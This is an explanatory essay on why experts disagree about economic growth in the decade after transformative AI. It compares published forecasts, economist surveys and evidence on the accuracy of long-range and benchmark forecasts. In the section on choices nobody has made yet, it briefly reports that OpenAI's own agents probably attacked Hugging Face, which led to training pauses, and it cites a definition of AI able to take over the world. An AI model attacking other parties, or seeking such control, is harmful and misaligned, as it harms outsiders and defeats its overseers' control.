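# Why Experts Disagree About the Decade After Transformative AI, and What Evidence Would Narrow the Gap

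## What is being forecast, and how far apart are the forecasts?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Experts disagree sharply about when it will arrive and what the following decade would look like. One Nobel laureate in economics expects AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth over the coming decade. Some people who work at AI companies talk of economies growing by 10, 15 or 30% a year. By comparison, income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving.

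Some of that gap is real disagreement, but some comes from people answering different questions in different units, so the terms need clarifying first.

Some researchers define transformative AI by what the systems can do, others by what happens to the economy. Davidson ties the term to "explosive growth", which he defines in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* as gross world product (the combined output of all countries) growing by more than 30% a year, roughly ten times today's rate. Including explosive growth in the definition settles in advance whether transformative AI would cause it.

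Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by ability. It means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do. Its definitions also range from strict to loose. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, describes the typical definition as requiring AI to beat the best human at any cognitive task. It also reports that some FAI scholars believe looser definitions already fit Claude Code, a programming tool. A forecast of what happens "after AGI" can therefore be only as clear as the definition of AGI it uses.

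Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital, and is economists' usual measure of technological progress. A factory raises its TFP when it makes more goods with the same workers and machines. If it makes more by buying extra machines, its output per worker rises but its TFP may not. Better technology also makes new machines worth buying, so a given rise in TFP usually brings a larger rise in output per worker. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated in 2024 that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to American TFP growth, equivalent to 0.4 to 0.9 points of growth in output per worker.

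### Which ten years?

"What will AI do to the economy in ten years?" can be about the decade from now to 2036 or the decade after transformative AI arrives, whenever that is.

Suppose two forecasters agree that output would grow by 20% a year once transformative AI exists, but one expects it in 2028 and the other in 2045. Their growth forecasts for the next ten calendar years will differ widely, even though they agree about the decade after arrival. Now suppose two others both expect transformative AI in 2045, but one thinks growth will then rise to 4% and the other to 30%. Both will forecast about 2% for the decade to 2036, and a survey about that decade would record them as agreeing.

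Put as a formula, a person's expected growth over the next ten years is

*p* × (growth if transformative AI arrives in time) + (1 − *p*) × (growth if it does not),

where *p* is the probability that it arrives early enough to matter. A low total can come from a low *p* or from a low figure in the first bracket, and the total alone does not reveal which.

Forecasts also differ in when their period begins. In 2023 the investment bank Goldman Sachs projected that AI would raise American labour productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year over the ten years following widespread adoption by businesses. People often quote this as a forecast for the coming decade. In the bank's reading of history, productivity booms started about twenty years after the breakthrough, when around half of businesses had adopted the technology.

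### Acceleration of what?

An acceleration is a rise in the rate of change. Three things could accelerate: AI itself, science and technology in general, and the economy. An acceleration in AI could set off one in science and technology, which could set off one in the economy, but each can also happen without the next.

AI has improved quickly without a visible change in the overall pace of research. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, a May essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Shenk (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes and has cut the time needed to solve some problems in structural biology from months to hours. Over the same period, patents per American researcher showed no obvious upturn, and drug approvals took as long as before. This is weak evidence against a speed-up in science, because patents are a rough proxy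 and discoveries take years to show up in such data. But it does show that fast progress in AI does not immediately speed up science.

Faster science does not necessarily mean faster economic growth either. A predicted protein shape adds almost nothing to GDP until somebody develops a drug from it, tests it and sells it. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (2026) take this kind of gap very seriously in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think the predicted explosion in its capabilities is already happening, linking to OpenAI's announcement of a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. But they still call economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years.

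The economy could speed up with little help from science. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute (part of the AI company Anthropic), Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) modelled an "extreme" scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and American growth reaches 15% a year. Nearly all of that growth comes from AI doing existing work. Faster innovation raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030, because research in the model still depends on physical tasks that AI does not perform. They consider this innovation estimate a probable lower bound, since the model leaves out some ways automation and research could feed each other.

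### What a growth rate does in ten years

An economy that grows at a rate *g* every year multiplies its output by (1 + *g*)¹⁰ over a decade. That factor is 1.22 at 2% growth, 1.63 at 5%, about 4 at 15%, and 13.8 at 30%. At 30%, the economy doubles about every two years and eight months.

The phrase "a century of progress in a decade" converts to an annual growth rate in the same way. A hundred years of 2% growth multiplies output by about 7.2. Fitting that into ten years takes growth of about 22% a year, since each year has to match ten years of growth at 2%.

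Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the annual growth rate that implies. Being twice as rich sounds like a lot, and it takes growth of 4.7% a year. Being ten times as rich takes 16.6%. They suspect that most people would forecast much lower growth if they started this way, which is plausible, though they don't present it as a finding.

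Readers can also confuse the growth rate an economy reaches with the rate it sustains. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, annual growth reaches 15% by 2030, but GDP that year is only 32% higher than it would have been without AI, because almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. A headline of "15% growth" could describe that scenario or a decade of growth at 15% a year, which would quadruple output.

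### The published range

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham lists the headline numbers and assumptions of 14 forecasts published between March 2023 and September 2025. The lowest is by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who multiplied the share of tasks that AI will affect by the cost savings on those tasks. The forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a University of Pennsylvania group that projects the effects of policy, is close to his. Forecasts from the OECD, the French economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and Goldman Sachs are in the middle. A set of scenarios by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh and the GATE model from the research institute Epoch AI give far higher numbers.

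Technologists mostly make their forecasts in essays and interviews. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*. The table adds Moll and Imas's own baseline.

| Forecast | Figure | Period | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, April 2024 | TFP at most 0.71% higher in total | Next 10 years | AI affects 4.6% of US tasks |
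| Penn Wharton, September 2025 | Productivity and GDP 1.5% higher in total | To 2035 | No new products, no gains in quality |
| OECD, December 2024 | TFP growth up 0.25–0.6 points a year | Next decade, US | Cost savings of 30% on affected tasks |
| Aghion and Bunel, June 2024 | Productivity growth up 0.68–1.3 points a year | Next decade | Gains like those from electricity or computers, or in line with early AI studies |
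| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | Labour productivity growth up just under 1.5 points a year | 10 years after widespread adoption | No robots; tasks of middling difficulty at most |
| Moll and Imas, September 2026 | GDP growth of 4–5% a year | Next 10–15 years | AI capabilities keep exploding |
| Amodei, February 2026 | GDP growth of 10–15% a year | No date in the quoted remark | Offered as something AI "could" do |
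| Korinek and Suh, March 2024 | Growth of about 18% a year | On the way to full automation | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI's GATE, March 2025 | World output growing 30% a year | By 2035 | The model's default settings |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | 30% a year "and beyond" | "The decade ahead" | AI moves past AGI to superintelligence |

The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas goes further and advises people to reckon with "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100% a year, but it could also mean three doublings over the decade. That would require growth of about 23% a year, which is extraordinary but in line with the other high forecasts.

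These numbers are easy to misuse. A chart published with Shenk's essay in AI Frontiers applies nine of them to American GDP, although, according to its caption, GATE models the whole world and the figure from the consultancy McKinsey covers 47 countries. Shenk also describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu and Korinek, which comes from dividing Korinek's 18% a year by Acemoglu's 0.71% over ten years. With both figures per year, the ratio is about 250, and it still compares Acemoglu's TFP figure with Korinek's GDP figure.

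The forecasts are also not independent of one another. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, forecast one of the larger effects among the official bodies in Cunningham's collection. They started by assuming 1.5 points of extra productivity growth a year, a figure based partly on work by Goldman Sachs. Aghion and Bunel got the lower of their two figures by putting different inputs into Acemoglu's formula. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out this comparison.

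The official estimates have hardly changed. In October 2026, Financial Express' *How AI could boost global growth*, relaying Reuters, put the OECD's estimate at 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, close to its mid-2025 estimate. The International Monetary Fund estimated that AI could add up to half a percentage point to world growth.

### What economists answer when polled

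The Clark Center at the University of Chicago regularly polls over 80 economists in the United States and Europe. In late 2025 it asked them whether AI adoption would lead to "a substantial increase" in the growth of real income per person in the US and Western Europe over the next ten years. Its *AI and Growth* gives the answers, weighted by each economist's confidence. Of the American panel, 47% were uncertain, 42% agreed, 4% strongly agreed and 8% disagreed. The European panel's answers were almost identical, with 50% uncertain, 42% agreeing, 2% strongly agreeing and 6% disagreeing.

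Close to half of each panel expects a substantial effect, but the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel* page defines "substantial" only as large enough to make a difference that matters. Some respondents gave numbers in their comments. Olivier Blanchard, who agreed with the statement, thought productivity growth would more likely than not rise by at least half a percentage point. Ricardo Reis of the London School of Economics suggested 0.6 to 1.3 points and called that significant. Added to growth of 2% a year, Reis's upper figure would raise output by 38% over a decade instead of 22%. An economist who expects gains of this size can agree with the Clark Center's statement and still find Amodei's numbers absurd.

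"Uncertain" was also the commonest answer two years earlier, when the Center asked about growth over the two decades after an initial ten years of AI use. In the Clark Center's *AI and Productivity Growth*, 19 of the 38 who answered were uncertain, 18 agreed, and only William Nordhaus of Yale disagreed. The answer is not always a shrug. Caroline Hoxby of Stanford chose it with the maximum confidence of 10 and explained that she had seen no analysis she found convincing. On unemployment the doubt runs deeper: when the Center asked in 2026 whether AI would substantially raise it in advanced countries over ten years, almost two-thirds of the American panel were uncertain, according to the Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?*

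Economists in other surveys lean towards optimism to a similar degree. Ilzetzki and Jain's *The impact of artificial intelligence on growth and employment* reports that in May 2023 most members of a European panel thought AI would raise world growth to between 4 and 6% a year, from an average of 4%. In a Financial Times survey, 54% of 94 economists expected important gains in many or almost all G20 countries over the next decade, according to *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*, which Búsqueda republished in Spanish in October 2026.

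### Comparing like with like

The Clark Center's questions didn't specify a level of AI ability, so each economist had to assume one. The published forecasts are conditional on a specified level, which accounts for much of the apparent gap. Korinek and Suh's 18% assumes AI that can do all work within twenty years, but their paper also includes a business-as-usual scenario in which full automation never comes. Aschenbrenner's 30% assumes AGI, followed by even more capable AI.

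The forecasts from Acemoglu, Penn Wharton, the OECD and Goldman Sachs rest on the opposite assumption, but they don't state it as a condition, so readers take the figures as plain predictions. Goldman Sachs, for example, counted only tasks up to level 4 on a 7-point difficulty scale and left out physical work. An economist could accept its figure for AI with those limits and Korinek and Suh's figure for AGI without contradiction.

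GATE is harder to classify because it calculates the pace of automation from investment in computing power instead of assuming AGI. But its 30% is the result under one set of parameters, and Ege Erdil, its lead author, has said that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years. Models and scenarios show what follows from their assumptions, and how likely those outcomes are is a separate claim. Korinek and colleagues assign no probabilities to their scenarios. Where researchers do state their confidence, it is often moderate. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly substitute for human labour, but thought high confidence in it unwarranted. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* is equally critical of people who are sure explosive growth is impossible.

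The fairest comparison is between people who accept very capable AI and still disagree about growth. That excludes Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points a year. Of the others, Moll and Imas put annual growth at 4 to 5%, Amodei at 10 to 15%, and Aschenbrenner at 30%. If each rate held for ten years, output would multiply by about 1.5 or 1.6 at Moll and Imas's rates, by between 2.6 and 4 at Amodei's, and by nearly 14 at Aschenbrenner's. Moll and Imas have bet money that American GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

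## Why is the decade after transformative AI so hard to forecast?

Anyone will be able to settle Moll and Imas's bet, because it specifies a country, a statistic and a final year. Forecasts for the decade after transformative AI usually have no start date, and they have other problems that more data about today's AI would not fix.

### An event with no past cases

Forecasters prefer to start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened before in similar circumstances. In 1997, a forecaster wondering whether Iran would test a nuclear weapon could count how many countries with weapons programmes had gone on to test one. Transformative AI has no past cases to count or compare, because no country has lived with it for ten years while another went without. People therefore turn to substitutes such as the industrial revolution or electricity, and disagree about which one fits.

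It also takes a long time to find out whether a forecast was wrong. If transformative AI arrives in 2045, a forecast of growth over the following decade can't be scored until 2055, and if it never arrives, the forecast can't be scored.

The starting conditions are unknown too. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares transformative AI arriving in 2028 with it arriving in 2035. In 2028 the United States would probably have the same president as now, and the leading AI companies and technologies would be much the same. By 2035 an investment bubble might have burst and eliminated some of those companies, China might be ahead in chips, and unemployment might be in double digits. The same AI system could have quite different effects in those two situations. Ord's median estimate for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three to a hundred years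 away, so a forecast based on his estimate has to average over dozens of possible decades.

### What the definition decides in advance

If transformative AI is defined by a growth threshold, such as Davidson's 30% or a lower one of 15%, then growth after it arrives is fast by definition, and all of the uncertainty is about whether such AI will ever appear. An economist who thinks growth can't exceed 5% will say that transformative AI will never appear.

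Defining AGI by what it can do doesn't settle how much it would affect economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. This is a demanding standard, but the system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. At that price, many firms would have little reason to replace anybody, so AGI could exist for some time without much effect on GDP. If the cost then fell to a hundredth of a salary, the system would still meet the same definition, but its effect could be enormous.

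Ord defines transformative AI as AI that both could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This definition guarantees faster science but not faster economic growth.

It may also be hard to say when any of these thresholds has been crossed. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley, but they can't say exactly when they walked into it. He mentions a *Nature* article arguing that current systems already count as AGI. He sets the bar higher, but calls the matter debatable. If two people date the start of the decade five years apart, the periods they are describing will overlap by only five years.

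### Outside the range of the data

Growth has been near 2% a year for a century, so economists have plenty of data on what moves it from 1.5% to 2.5%. In official figures, the United States grew by more than 15% a year from 1941 to 1943 as it mobilised for war, but no leading economy has sustained such a rate for a decade. The inputs to economists' forecasts have a similar limit. For example, the OECD's assumed cost saving of 30% is reasonable for a tool that helps a worker, but it is no guide to what happens when a machine does the whole job and the worker leaves.

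Small differences in growth rates compound, and they matter even more if the rates themselves keep rising, as they might after transformative AI. For example, two economies of equal size might both grow by 3% in the first year. If growth then rises by one percentage point each year in the first economy and three points in the second, it reaches 12% and 30% respectively in year ten. The second economy is only 2% larger than the first after two years, but more than twice as large after ten, having multiplied its output by 4.5 instead of 2.1. At the end of year two, a forecaster would have to distinguish these paths using a single year in which growth was 6% instead of 4%, a difference that an ordinary recovery from a recession could produce.

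### Choices that nobody has made yet

How quickly AI changes the economy depends partly on what companies and governments decide, and some of their decisions will be reactions to surprises. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). That summer, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September, OpenAI paused again, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

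Between those pauses, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

A lasting agreement to slow AI development, unlike a two-week pause, would greatly change a ten-year forecast. So would a race between governments that removed every restraint. Growth models take such choices as given, so they can show what happens if AI automates half of cognitive work by 2030, but not whether governments would allow it.

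### What GDP would miss

Even a forecaster who could see the future might struggle to put a growth rate on it, because when prices collapse, GDP growth can depend heavily on which year's prices are used to measure it. Suppose legal advice makes up 1% of an economy's output. AI then cuts its price by 99%, people use twenty times as much of it, and nothing else changes. Total output has risen by 19% measured at the old prices but by only 0.2% at the new ones.

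Both figures are valid. American statisticians take the geometric mean of the two, which gives about 9%. They also update the prices they use every year. If the price of legal advice fell steadily over five years instead of all at once, with demand responding in proportion, the same method would give a total rise of less than 2%, even though people would end up with the same amount of legal advice.

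New goods are even harder to measure because they have no earlier price to compare with. A cheap pill that replaces a lifetime of expensive treatment can lower measured output. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same world in 2045 but forecast very different growth rates.

### How experts have done over 25 years

All this makes success look unlikely, but it doesn't show that long-range forecasters fail. Testing that means collecting forecasts, waiting a few decades and scoring them, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock has done on a small scale. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) covers forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead.

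The forecasters judged how likely countries such as Pakistan, North Korea and Brazil were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test. The 1997 group also judged whether borders would change, through secession or through war and negotiation. The 1988 group had 13 people, four of them specialists in nuclear weapons. The 1997 group had 34, of whom 11 counted as nuclear specialists and nine as border specialists.

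Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Saying 90% for something that happens scores 0.01, and saying 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Specialists had an average error score of 0.034 on nuclear weapons, compared with 0.057 for highly educated generalists. The specialists also beat a formula that was given, in advance, the rate at which such changes would occur. Expertise gave no advantage on borders, where specialists averaged 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a negligible difference. Forecasts on both topics were less accurate the further ahead they were made, and the error grew about two and a half times faster for borders.

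Expertise helps with forecasts about bombs but not with forecasts about borders. Tetlock and colleagues think it plausible that this is because the engineering needed for a bomb rests on much better-defined principles than the politics of secession. If so, forecasts about the decade after transformative AI should vary in quality by topic. How many chips the world can make and how much electricity they need seem closer to the engineering of a bomb, while how fast hospitals reorganise and what voters will tolerate seem closer to the politics of secession. A growth forecast depends on both kinds of question.

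This study supports only tentative conclusions. The samples are tiny, the forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of all their answers were zero. More importantly, the researchers deliberately chose things that change slowly, to make forecasting easier. They acknowledge that their questions were easy and that they asked them in a calm period. The decade after transformative AI will be turbulent if the technology is as transformative as its name implies.

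In 1997, the study's proliferation experts gave nuclear war within ten years an average probability of 5%, while the other forecasters gave it 13%. No war came, so the experts scored better. Had one broken out by 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). Economists who give explosive growth a very small probability are in a similar position. Each year without it improves their record but barely tests whether the probability they gave was too low.

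### Why there are so few records to study

Luke Muehlhauser looked for more evidence of this kind, and in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* he explains why he learned so little. He couldn't find a study that scored a large and varied collection of forecasts reaching ten years or more ahead and avoided a list of basic flaws. He also commissioned a new study from researchers who had done similar work, but its results were difficult to learn from too.

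Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Chess computers were superb by then, but it's unclear whether they count. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would come into use between 1971 and 1991. The internet could make this true in several different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

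Even precise forecasts can be hard to check because data are missing. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources found for checking it counted only those aged 15 and over, and the two sources differed substantially. Hardly any forecasters said how confident they were, and there is seldom a simple baseline, such as a continued trend, for judging whether a correct forecast was difficult. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent forecasting exercises ever checked the forecasts afterward.

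Tetlock's better-known Good Judgment Project established the reputation of superforecasters, generalists with a documented record of unusual accuracy, but most of its questions looked only one to six months ahead. Open Philanthropy therefore treats it as weak evidence about forecasts of ten years or more. Muehlhauser also found that people exaggerate the decline in expert accuracy reported in Tetlock's earlier studies. Those studies are famous for showing that accuracy falls towards chance within five years, but the fall was smaller than Muehlhauser had assumed when he first heard the claim.

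### AI forecasts that have come due

There are at least a number of short-range forecasts about AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. Three of the AI questions were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

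| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These are poor results for the superforecasters and mediocre ones for the experts. A forecaster who gave an event a 25% chance isn't proved wrong when it happens. The four misses are also closer to one miss than to four, because they all stem from unexpectedly fast progress in language models. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

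The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it showed no advantage over extending the trend. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned things that moved slowly. The tournament's most successful method, assuming that trends continue, is hard to apply to the decade after transformative AI because experts disagree about whether they will.

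The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of what computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the general public believe about AI. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

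The test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five of them. According to a comment under the institute's post, the four best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. The median forecast amounted to two problems, so it was off by three. That is a real error, but a less dramatic one than the five years of progress in a few weeks that the dates suggest.

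The survey of April and May 2026 gives a clearer example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the figure had risen by 84% of the increase that the median expert forecast by the end of the year.

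The survey stayed open until 11 May, so a few people may have known the new result when they answered. The experts' forecast could still turn out right if progress stalls. Their forecast for reaching eight hours looks more likely to be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave even odds of reaching that length by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from 3.1 hours.

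### Do missed benchmarks say anything about the economy?

A technologist might also dismiss cautious growth forecasts because of this record, arguing that people who underestimated AI in 2022, and again in 2025 and 2026, may be underestimating its effects for the same reason. This argument has some merit when a forecaster expects modest growth because she expects weak AI, since stronger AI should then raise her forecast.

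But this argument mostly concerns *p*, the probability that transformative AI arrives early enough to matter, and has much less bearing on growth once such AI exists. Moll and Imas already accept that AI abilities are exploding and still forecast growth of 4 to 5% a year, so another surprising mathematics score gives them no reason to change their forecast.

The same forecasters who were too pessimistic about software in the tournament were too optimistic about two climate technologies. For 2024, the superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Progress in these fields depends on building plants and finding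 customers, and many of AI's economic effects will too. Two technologies are too few, though, to establish that forecasters are generally too optimistic about hardware.

Accuracy on short-run questions has also not shown, so far, whose long-run forecasts to believe. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run scores with their estimates of the long-run risks to humanity, the correlations were all close to zero. The best short-run forecasters were spread across the whole range of opinion. This finding is about catastrophic risk rather than growth, so it applies here only by analogy.

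LEAP provides some evidence on how forecasters connect benchmark progress with effects on society. Its panellists rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards get a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, AI progressed rapidly on benchmarks, but the average rating rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The panellists may think test scores have little to do with effects on society, or they may be slow to change their minds, and we can't tell which from the averages.

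Some forecasts of social effects will be scored in 2030, when the tournament's next batch of questions comes due. These include labour force participation in rich countries and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. LEAP has asked what share of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies will have a year of experience or less. That share has fallen from 15% in 2023 to about 7% now, and the median expert expects it to stay near 7% through 2040. Such questions are a better test of AI's effect on the world than an Olympiad medal, but none of them will cover the decade after transformative AI unless transformative AI arrives soon.

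### The same question in different words

Part of the spread in expert forecasts comes from the questionnaires. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 researchers answered different, randomly assigned questions.

Some survey respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2116. Both groups were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation,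 or come close. Yet the two forecasts are 69 years apart, and the two earlier surveys also had gaps of more than 60 years.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the occupations question produced forecasts seven decades later than the tasks question. In the preprint, they suggest that respondents may have associated occupations with physical work, or may have thought about adoption despite being told not to. Those who received the occupations question had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and these concrete examples may have made full automation seem further off. Only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference matters more after a summer in which the two leading companies paused parts of their training, though it's hard to believe that it accounts for a gap of seven decades.

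The format of the answer also affects the forecast. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for set dates, and the other half gave dates for set probabilities. For machines that can do every task, the first group's forecasts reached 50% after 34 years and the second group's after 17. The 2047 figure gives the two formats equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. A careless writer could quote either 2040 or 2116 from the same survey as what AI researchers think.

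LEAP has also had a wording problem. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked panellists to predict which of several scenarios the panel would judge closest to reality. After readers objected, the institute changed the description in *Introducing LEAP*. The 23% is now described as the chance that the world will most closely mirror a rapid scenario that matches some of the claims people make about fast AI progress. The panel's AGI forecast also depends on the panel's own judgement. Assuming AGI comes before 2100, the experts' median forecast is 2050, but the question concerns the year in which most panellists will agree that AGI exists. A panellist who thinks AGI will arrive in 2035 could still give a much later date because she expects her colleagues to take longer to agree.

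In the AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked how likely a dramatic rise in the worldwide rate of technological progress would be within two years of machines that can do every task, and within thirty years. The median answers were 20% for two years and 80% for thirty, but they didn't ask about ten years.

We can estimate the missing ten-year probability by assuming that the chance is the same every year. The median of 20% within two years then implies 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, over ten years, while the median of 80% within thirty years implies 1 − 0.2^(1/3), or 42%. The two medians don't fit a single constant chance, so the survey supports anything from 42% to 67%. These estimates are for technological progress and don't cover its effect on GDP.

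## Do experts disagree about AI's abilities or about their effects?

Most surveys ask for a single growth forecast, so a low figure could reflect doubts about AI's progress or about its effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked about the two separately and found that economists disagree much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how likely it is to arrive soon. A few months earlier, Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite.

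### How the survey separated the two questions

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public completed a questionnaire that took eight hours on average. Of the AI experts, 27 worked at AI companies and 25 worked on AI policy.

Everyone read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all programming jobs that take five days, and robots do the dishes as quickly as people. In the rapid scenario, AI is better than people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, cuts research projects from years to months or days, and controls robots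 that can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people are today.

The scenarios describe AI's abilities but not its adoption, so a respondent could assume rapid progress and still expect hospitals to take decades to use it. Respondents gave the probability that a panel would judge each scenario the best match to reality. They then forecast growth, employment and inequality, first without assuming any particular scenario and then assuming each in turn.

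### What they forecast

On average, economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%, 61% in total. But their median forecast for American GDP growth was 2.5% a year for both 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, hardly more than the recent 2.4%. In their written explanations, they mostly cited slow adoption, ageing populations, political trouble, and shortages of energy and chips.

If progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.3% in the first period and 3.5% in the second. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001.

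Economists also expect labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, or to 59.2% if it is slow. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference of 4.2 percentage points, roughly ten million people, to AI.

| Group | Growth in 2045–2049, overall view | Growth in 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid | Middle half of answers if rapid |
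|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.0–4.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 3.1–10.0% |
| Economists and AI experts together | 2.9% | 4.0% | 3.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.6–5.0% |
| General public | about 3% | 4.5% | 3.1–7.0% |

In their abstract, Karger and colleagues say that experts forecast growth of "around 4%" under rapid progress. As the third row shows, that is the median for economists and AI experts together, and the economists' own figure is 3.5%. The 55% for labour force participation is the same for both.

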